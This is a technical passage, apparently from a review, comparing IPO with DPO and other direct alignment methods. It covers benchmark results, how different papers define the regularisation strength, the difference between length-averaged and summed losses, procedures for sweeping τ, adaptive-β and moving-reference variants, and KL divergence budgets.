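In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods with the same procedure. Every model had supervised fine-tuning, then one pass of preference training. For IPO, they tried six values of τ from 0.0007 to 0.1 on the Llama and Mistral models, and seven from 0.0005 to 0.2 on the Qwen models. They combined these values with three or four learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days, which helps explain why so many papers test their baselines at only a few settings.

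The tests covered three kinds of task. For Reddit summaries, GPT-4o compared 500 outputs with reference summaries. For general instructions, the models trained on UltraFeedback and took AlpacaEval 2, with its correction for length, and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests that a language model also judges. For mathematics, the team checked final answers on six benchmarks, so no judge's taste could affect the result. All figures are percentages:

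| Model and test | Before | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 35.6 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.3 | 26.8 | 28.2 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArenaHard | 2.6 | 19.0 | 19.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 22.2 | 30.2 | 30.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 24.0 | 32.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |

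DPO and IPO differ by at most 1.4 points in any row, while preference training added between 6 and 56 points. IPO's largest lead, on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, could easily be due to chance, because IPO's score there has a standard error of 0.8. DPO's half-point lead in mathematics at 14 billion parameters is slightly larger than the variation between sampling seeds would suggest. On MT-Bench, judged by Kimi K2.5, DPO led IPO by 0.1 points with both Llama models.

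With Mistral 7B, whether IPO or SimPO did better depended on the benchmark. IPO had the best AlpacaEval 2 score of all eight methods, 24.5%, but it scored 15.9% on ArenaHard, well behind SimPO's 22.3%.

The comparison between DPO and IPO is fair in the most important respect, because each was tested with 18 combinations of τ and learning rate on the Llama models. The reported AlpacaEval 2 scores are the highest from each grid of settings, so they slightly overstate every method's performance. Averaging each method's three best configurations reduces this effect and gives 27.1% for IPO, 27.0% for SimPO and 26.2% for DPO at 8 billion parameters. At 3 billion, DPO and IPO both average 11.2%.

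With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO and IPO both did best at the highest learning rate tested, and with Mistral they both did best at the lowest, so either method might have improved further outside that range.

These results also cast doubt on some of IPO's poor scores elsewhere. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, IPO scored 8 to 10 points below SimPO when training started from base models. In the tuned comparison, it scored slightly above SimPO on the same benchmark with similar models. The two comparisons used different supervised training and different versions of Llama, so tuning may not explain the whole change.

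*Margin Adaptive DPO* reported an even larger deficit for IPO on Reddit summaries, but tested no τ below 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that IPO did best on that task with τ at 0.005. They used a different model, and a twofold difference in τ may not explain so large a deficit, but the test in *Margin Adaptive DPO* probably did not show IPO at its best.

### Why the tuned losses perform alike

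IPO's best τ was lower than DPO's in all six set-ups:

| Set-up | Best τ for DPO | Best τ for IPO | IPO's target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instructions | 0.01 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 0.003 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Mistral 7B, instructions | 0.005 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.005 | 100 |

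The ratio between the two values ranges from 2 to 10, roughly in line with the factor of about 4 expected from how the losses behave near the reference.

With a target gap of 500, IPO's objective would limit the KL divergence only to 500, even if the compared responses had come from the reference policy. That is far above the levels at which Tang and colleagues saw quality fall, so at such settings the finite target may have had little influence on where training ended.

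The two losses can be compared directly at the best settings for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures below follow from the gradient formulas and give the push on a pair as a percentage of its initial size:

| Gap h | IPO, τ = 0.001 | DPO, τ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 93% |
| 100 | 80% | 85% |
| 200 | 60% | 71% |
| 500 | 0% | 36% |
| 1,000 | −100% | 9% |

IPO and DPO weight the pairs almost identically up to a gap of about 100. Their gradients differ greatly in absolute size, but Adam, the optimiser in these runs, cancels most of that difference. The two methods would behave clearly differently only if many gaps grew into the hundreds. Many pairs probably never reached gaps that large, because one pass over UltraFeedback took about 480 updates at a learning rate of at most one millionth. If so, the short training run did more than either loss to keep the policy near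 the reference.

This explanation is less convincing for mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where IPO's best target was only 10. The target could have taken effect during training, yet IPO and DPO still scored within 0.2 points of each other, so having a finite target made no visible difference.

None of these runs tests the situation Azar and colleagues designed IPO for, in which training continues until the policy has fitted nearly every label. An experiment with many passes over a small dataset, and with τ tuned separately for each loss, would better test whether the finite target prevents overfitting.

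### Losses on pairs and on single responses

A larger difference appeared between pairwise and pointwise methods. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) are *pairwise*, meaning their losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four methods are *pointwise*, meaning they separately push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down.

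With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the pairwise methods averaged 5.1 points more than the pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 more on ArenaHard. Every pairwise method scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than every pointwise one. If the eight methods were labelled "pairwise" or "pointwise" at random, only one of the 70 possible arrangements would give a difference that large. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B, and with Qwen2.5 14B in mathematics. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model the results were mixed, and on Reddit summaries nearly every method scored above 90%.

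Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to the average score of the responses to each prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise loss. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the average, which does not help the model rank the responses.

They tested this idea with very small networks on artificial data, averaging over 1,000 random seeds. When the average score was the same for every prompt, both groups of methods ranked responses equally well. When it varied, the pointwise methods fell behind in networks of intermediate size. The smallest networks could not learn the task well with either type of loss, and the largest had enough capacity to learn both the average scores and the ranking. The language models showed a similar pattern, but the similarity alone does not establish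 the cause.

Cal-DPO, one of the pointwise methods, scored 23.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with IPO's 28.2%. It adds a separate target for each response to a logistic loss, 1/(2τ) for the log-ratio of the preferred response and −1/(2τ) for that of the rejected one. Such targets might be expected to improve on IPO because, as described earlier, both likelihoods in a pair can fall without changing IPO's loss.

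Cal-DPO's best τ for that model was 0.0003, which sets a target of raising the preferred response's log-probability by about 1,667. Most responses could never reach that target, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero. The added terms therefore mainly kept pushing the likelihood of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, so the experiment was not quite a test of fixing the likelihoods in place.

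### How much supervised training IPO needs

Saeidi and colleagues found that IPO and DPO did poorly in conversation without prior supervised fine-tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues later measured how much of this fine-tuning preference methods need. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a dataset of about 208,000 synthetic conversations, and then applied each preference method with its best settings.

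With 10% of the conversations, about 21,000, all the methods reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval 2 score they achieved with the full dataset. With only 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than most of the alternatives. Both use a reference policy, which may help when the starting model is weak, but the experiment did not isolate that factor. The team also kept the settings that had worked best after full supervised training, so a different τ might have suited the weaker starting models.

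## Choosing the regularisation strength

The best published settings for IPO correspond to target gaps from about 1 to 500. Differences in models and datasets explain part of this range, but papers also define the regularisation strength differently. For example, a setting of 0.1 means a target gap of 5 in the original notation and 0.05 in another paper's.

### Converting between papers

Most papers write the regularisation strength as β rather than τ, but they don't all define β the same way. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024) and *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) use β for the same quantity as τ. Tang and colleagues, and Rafailov and colleagues in their 2024 study of over-optimisation, write the loss as (βh − 1)², which makes the target for h twice as large as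 it would be with τ set to the same value. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 study of sampling, use β for the inverse of τ.

| Source | Target gap | Conversion | Setting for a target of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | 1/(2τ) | none | τ = 0.01 |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 1/(2β) | β = τ | β = 0.01 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 1/(2β) | β = τ | β = 0.01 |
| Tang and colleagues; Rafailov and colleagues (2024) | 1/β | β = 2τ | β = 0.02 |
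| Chen and colleagues (2026) | β/2 | β = 1/τ | β = 100 |

The best setting for the squared loss in Tang and colleagues' first sweep was about 1, which is about 0.5 in the original IPO notation. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and IPO at equal β, which made IPO's target twice as large as in the original definition. IPO still ended closer than DPO to the reference model.

The papers also multiply the loss by different constants, which changes the effective learning rate. This table gives the strength of the first push on h:

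| Form of the loss | First push | At τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| (h − 1/(2τ))² | 1/τ | 100 |
| τ(h − 1/(2τ))² | 1 | 1 |
| (2τh − 1)² | 4τ | 0.04 |
| (τh − 1/2)² | τ | 0.01 |

All four forms have the same minimum, but under plain gradient descent, switching from the first to the last requires a learning rate 10,000 times higher to get the same training run. Sweeping τ at a fixed learning rate also changes the step size in every form except the second. Adam cancels most of these effects, but gradient clipping happens before Adam rescales the gradient. With the first form and a small τ, nearly every batch may exceed the clipping limit.

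### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

The original loss uses the log-probability of a whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. Some implementations divide each response's log-ratio by its length first:

h_avg = (1/|yw|) · log[π(yw)/πref(yw)] − (1/|yl|) · log[π(yl)/πref(yl)]

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. At τ = 0.1, the target is 5 nats (units of natural logarithm) for the whole response if the code sums, and 5 nats per token if it averages. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the averaged target amounts to a total gap of 500. If the preferred response starts at −1 per token, it can contribute at most 1 of the 5 nats. The rest has to come from the rejected response, whose tokens must become about 55 times less likely on average.

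When both responses have n tokens, an averaged loss with strength nτ has the same target as a summed loss with strength τ. No single factor works for a dataset of mixed lengths. Averaging also gives each token of the shorter response more weight, so it changes the direction of the updates as well as their size.

Grinsztajn and colleagues, who include Azar, derive the averaged loss from a modified objective. They replace each response's probability under the reference with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. They then solve the usual regularised problem and reverse the replacement. In the solution, the log-ratio of a response is proportional to its length:

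log[π(y)/πref(y)] = |y| · (R(y)/β − log Z)

where R is the reward and Z depends only on the prompt. IPO's limit of e^(1/τ) on the change in a response's probability therefore no longer holds for whole responses.

The summed and averaged versions were both tested on Reddit summaries with Llama 2 7B, using a reward model to label the pairs and score the results. The best strength for IPO was 0.01 with sums and 0.3 with averages. For DPO, it was 0.1 with sums and 3 with averages. The paper's main text describes the averaged settings as ten times the originals, but the values in the appendix differ by a factor of 30. The models' summaries were roughly 40 to 60 tokens long, so the equal-length rule predicts a factor of 40 to 60. The factor of 30 is reasonably close to that, given that the settings in the sweep were about three times apart.

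Over the first one and a half passes through the data, training with the averaged losses gave higher rewards for summaries of a given length. By the end of the second pass, both versions had begun to exploit the reward model. The averaged version did so more, producing summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation. The experiment therefore supports averaging only with early stopping.

TRL, a widely used open library for preference training, has offered IPO as an option in its DPO code. According to version 0.9.4 of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the IPO loss averages over tokens while the DPO loss sums. The documentation attributed the averaging to the IPO paper, but Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that the paper does not discuss whether to average or sum and includes experiments only on bandits. The default strength was 0.1 for every loss, so a developer who changed only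 the loss type would have moved from a summed DPO loss to an averaged IPO loss with the strength still at 0.1.

The 2026 version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* no longer mentions averaging in its entry for IPO, and it lists a separate length-normalised loss for DPO. Anyone who copies a setting into TRL should check the source code of the installed version. A practical test is to train for a few steps, take one pair of responses with different lengths, and compare the code's loss with a hand calculation. (Before training, both versions give the same loss, because every gap is zero.)

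### Choosing candidates and running the sweep

The reference model's log-odds on the training pairs give a sensible range for τ. For each pair, a developer computes c = log πref(yw) − log πref(yl), using the same summing or averaging as the loss. IPO can reverse a pair that the reference misranks by |c| only if 1/(2τ) is larger than |c|. The quartiles of |c| among the misranked pairs therefore show which values of τ would let IPO reverse a quarter, half or three quarters of them. Reversing all of them is a poor goal, because many of the largest differences reflect only response length.

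Candidates should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for instance 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003. Learning rate and training length also limit the gaps, so the sweep should include at least two learning rates and save checkpoints during each run. Three measurements help to interpret the results:

- the win rate of the policy's answers to held-out prompts against a fixed opponent, such as the reference
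- the KL divergence, estimated on fresh responses from the policy
- the distribution of h, on training pairs and on held-out pairs

KL figures from different papers are seldom comparable, because some are per token and others per response, and some papers reverse the direction of the divergence. If the compared responses came from the reference model, a measured KL above the earlier limit of 1/(2τ) means training has moved probability in ways IPO's objective would not allow.

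TRL records the average of βh as the reward margin. Under IPO's original formula, the target for this margin is 0.5 at every regularisation strength, so recovering the average h requires dividing by β.

### Signs of overfitting and underfitting

When the model overfits, the gaps on training pairs approach 1/(2τ), while the gaps on held-out pairs stop growing and more of them turn negative. The KL divergence keeps rising, but the win rate levels off or falls.

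Disagreement among labellers makes memorisation easier to detect. If 80% of people prefer one response in a typical pair, a model that has learned the general preference has gaps of about 0.3/τ in favour of the popular response. About a fifth of training pairs then have a negative gap, because their recorded winner is the less popular response. If nearly every training pair instead has a gap of 0.5/τ in favour of its recorded winner, the model has memorised individual labels.

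An underfitted policy has a low KL divergence, and its win rate is still rising as τ falls. If the log-ratio gaps between preferred and rejected responses have reached the values that the labels and τ imply, τ is too large. If the gaps are still far below them, the run needs more steps or a higher learning rate, and a smaller τ will help little.

Training loss is a poor guide for choosing τ because its scale depends on τ. The loss starts at 1/(4τ²), which is 25 at τ = 0.1 and 2,500 at τ = 0.01. Multiplying by 4τ² makes every run start at 1. If a fraction p of people prefer the more popular response in every pair, a model that learns only this general preference cannot reduce the rescaled loss below 4p(1 − p), which is 0.64 for p = 0.8. A rescaled training loss below this value means that the model has started to memorise labels. The loss also doesn't show whether the likelihoods of both responses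 have fallen.

Reward accuracy depends only on the sign of h, so a gap of 0.01 counts the same as a gap of 50. Disagreement among labellers also limits how high it can go. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6% of pairs. If their choices were independent draws from one population, solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726 gives p = 0.84 for the share who prefer the more popular answer, so even perfect knowledge of the population's preferences would match at most about 84% of single labels. Higher accuracy on such training data is a sign of memorisation. Shi and colleagues also found that a larger gap does not imply better answers.

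### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 20,000 pairs with one label each, and about 80% of people agree on a typical pair. The reference misranks 45% of the pairs, and among these the quartiles of |c| are 4, 12 and 30. Reversing half of them requires a target above 12, so τ must be below 0.042. Reversing three quarters requires τ below 0.017. The five candidates listed above cover this range. The developer trains a model with each and compares its answers to 1,000 held-out prompts with the reference's. The figures in this table are invented:

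| τ | Target gap | Median h, training | Median h, held-out | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.03 | 16.7 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 38 | 14 | 27 | 63% |
| 0.003 | 167 | 61 | 15 | 45 | 56% |

With 80% agreement, the expected median gap is 0.3/τ. The first two runs have reached it on both the training and held-out pairs, and their win rates are well below the best, so their regularisation is too strong. At τ = 0.01, the training median of 38 exceeds the expected 30, while the held-out median is only 14. That run has memorised labels, and its extra divergence has not improved its answers. At τ = 0.003, the training median is far below the expected 100, so the learning rate and the number of steps determined where the run ended, and reducing τ further would change little.

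The best value of τ is probably near 0.03. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between 66% and 63% is not decisive. The developer could try 0.05 and 0.02, then compare the leading models' answers directly on new prompts. If the models tie, the larger τ is the safer choice because it keeps the policy closer to the reference.

### Adjusting the strength for each pair

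Some methods change the regularisation during training, which could reduce the need for a sweep. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, propose ε-DPO, which keeps DPO's loss but chooses β for each pair at every step. The method estimates how the policy's log-odds for the preferred response would change if β were slightly smaller or larger. It approximates the two alternative policies by combining the current policy's logits f (its raw token scores) with those of the reference:

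- for β/(1 + ε): (1 + ε)f − εf_ref
- for β/(1 − ε): (1 − ε)f + εf_ref

If the smaller β raises the log-odds and the larger one lowers them, the method uses β/(1 + ε) for that pair. If the reverse holds, it uses β/(1 − ε). Otherwise, it leaves β unchanged. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step. DPO already computes the logits from the policy and the reference model, so the method needs no extra passes through either.

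Combining the policies in this way over whole responses would give log-odds of c + (1 ± ε)h, and the rule would depend only on the sign of h. ε-DPO instead renormalises at each token, which adds a correction. For small ε, the method lowers β when h is greater than K_w − K_l, where K_w and K_l are the KL divergences between the policy's and the reference's next-token distributions, summed along the preferred and rejected responses respectively. It therefore loosens the regularisation on pairs where the policy has learned the preference by more than its general drift accounts for, and tightens it on the others.

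ε-DPO's length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 were 46.4% with Llama 3 8B Instruct and 35.6% with Mistral 7B Instruct. They were about 6 and 9 points higher than DPO's, and 11 and 15 points higher than IPO's. On MT-Bench, IPO did slightly better than ε-DPO with the Llama model, at 8.3 against 8.0, and tied with it on the Mistral model. Lee and colleagues took the DPO and IPO scores from the SimPO paper, and searched 12 combinations of learning rate and ε for their own method.

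The paper attributes the gains to adjusting β for each pair. At the selected ε of 0.01, however, two pairs in the same batch can differ in β by only about 2%. The starting β can drift much further, and would fall a hundredfold after about 460 updates if β were lowered for every pair. The drift may therefore matter more than the differences between pairs. Applying the same average β to every pair in a batch would test this.

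The paper does not combine ε-DPO's control with IPO's loss, and doing so directly could reverse the control's effect. As noted earlier, raising the strength makes the first gradients larger in DPO but smaller in the original IPO loss. ε-DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs the policy is unsure about, whereas the same rule under IPO would give them less. Multiplying the IPO loss by τ² would give these pairs more weight early in training, as intended.

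### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues keep the regularisation strength fixed and instead update the reference model during training. They call this a trust-region approach, and its IPO version TR-IPO. A *soft* update sets the reference's weights at every step to a weighted average of the current policy's weights, with weight α, and the old reference's, with weight 1 − α. A *hard* update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. For IPO, soft updates lengthened training by 7% and hard updates by 3%.

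The motivation for resetting the reference is that DPO's loss flattens as the gaps grow, which could make it hard to reverse an early fall in both likelihoods. Resetting restores the curvature. This argument has also been applied to IPO, but it is weaker there because the IPO loss has the same curvature in h everywhere. A simpler explanation for the effect of resetting is that a moving reference loosens the regularisation. As described earlier, this can lead to collapse if it continues for long enough.

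A moving reference greatly weakens the effect of IPO's finite target. Suppose training raises a pair's log-odds by δ per step. If mixing the weights mixes the log-odds in the same proportions, the gap from the moving reference settles at (1 − α)δ/α. At α = 0.8, that is a quarter of one step's progress. Because the gap stays near zero, IPO keeps raising the log-odds at almost full strength. With hard updates every 32 steps in a run of about 480 steps, the total gap from the original reference can grow to as much as 15 times the target.

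In the three-step toy problem from the over-optimisation study, TR-IPO raised the probability of the preferred sequence and reduced the leak to sequences outside the preference pair that occurs under ordinary IPO. On language models, the largest gains came with Llama 3 8B:

| Starting model and test | IPO | Soft updates, α = 0.8 | Hard updates, every 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 14.4% | 29.5% | 28.1% |
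| Base, ArenaHard | 17.8% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 35.6% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Instruct, ArenaHard | 30.5% | 33.8% | 34.5% |

The IPO baselines come from the SimPO paper. In the tuned comparison described earlier, ordinary IPO reached 28.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, so a weak baseline may explain much of the 15-point gain on the base model. Within the paper's own runs, though, more frequent updating raised the score from 15.1% at α = 0.1 to 29.5% at α = 0.8, and training became unstable at α = 0.9.

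Gorbatovski and colleagues got mixed results when they compared TR-IPO with IPO on dialogue and Reddit summaries, using Pythia models of three sizes and both soft and hard updates. GPT-4 preferred TR-IPO in 7 of the 12 comparisons, but TR-IPO with soft updates lost to IPO on summaries at every model size. TR-IPO's largest lead, 52.5% to 38.2%, was on summaries from the 6.9-billion-parameter model with hard updates every 512 steps. Given the paper's dataset and batch sizes, that run lasted about 573 steps, so the reference changed only once, about 61 steps before the end. By then the learning rate had fallen to about an eighth of its peak, if it decayed to zero. A change that late seems unlikely to have caused a 14-point lead.

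A lower τ might have the same effect as a moving reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on dialogue with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, varying the regularisation strength for IPO and for TR-IPO, the version with a moving reference. At high KL divergences, TR-IPO's answers to 150 provocative prompts scored better than IPO's. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, TR-DPO moved further from the reference than ordinary DPO and did worse than ε-DPO at the same divergence. It is therefore still unclear whether a moving reference uses its extra divergence efficiently.

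The best update schedule also varied. Hard updates every 64 steps gave 25.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with the Llama base model, well above the baseline. But on dialogue, the small Pythia model trained with the same interval lost to the one trained with ordinary IPO by 53.0% to 31.2%. Updating the reference therefore adds another setting to tune, and τ still has to be chosen.

### The KL budget and the size of the dataset

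More comparisons should justify a larger move from the reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much larger. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in average true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across responses, and p is the chance that a given response is a suitable answer to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence than about log(pM) brings no further gain in this bound and risks over-optimisation. Allowing less wastes information in the data.

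The bound assumes that rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution and that the choice of pairs does not depend on them. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these suit a given prompt. Nothing is known about any other response, so its expected reward is the average. At best, a policy can choose the response with the highest reward among the 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ · √(2 log(2pM)) above the mean. The part of the bound that contains K comes from a separate argument, which limits how much reward a policy can gain by moving a given distance from one that ignores rewards.

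For 20,000 comparisons, log(1 + 2pM) is 10.6 if p = 1 and 6.0 if p = 0.01. Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds only 2.3 to either figure. In the worked example, the best run had a divergence of 8. The two runs with smaller τ did worse, and their divergences exceeded even the larger budget of 10.6. But p is an idealised measure of how far comparisons carry over between prompts, and nobody knows its value for a real dataset.

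Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true rewards. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The data therefore clearly support slow growth but only weakly support the square root. The fits test the recommended budget only indirectly, because they predict the height of the peak rather than the divergence at which it occurs.

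The upper bound covers any policy learned from the comparisons, so it applies to IPO under the same assumptions. The recommended budget is harder to apply to IPO. Aouad and colleagues limit the divergence directly, whereas IPO's loss only limits gaps on the recorded pairs. They tested response selection and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training to future work. Their theory assumes independent rewards, which rules out learning about one response from similar ones, as language models routinely do. It also treats noise as random, so the budget doesn't account for biases that labellers share.

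Nor does the budget translate into a useful value of τ. Suppose the compared responses come from the reference, each is individually rare, and everyone agrees on their order. Win rates are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for small τ the optimal IPO policy has a KL divergence of about

log(1/τ) − 1

The divergence budget is 1.3 at τ = 0.1 and 3.6 at τ = 0.01. A divergence of 10.6 would require a τ of about 0.000009, far below any value in the published sweeps. Real runs reach such divergences at ordinary settings because they also move probability to responses outside the data, as in Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs. The budget is therefore more useful as a rough check on the divergence measured during training than as a formula for τ.
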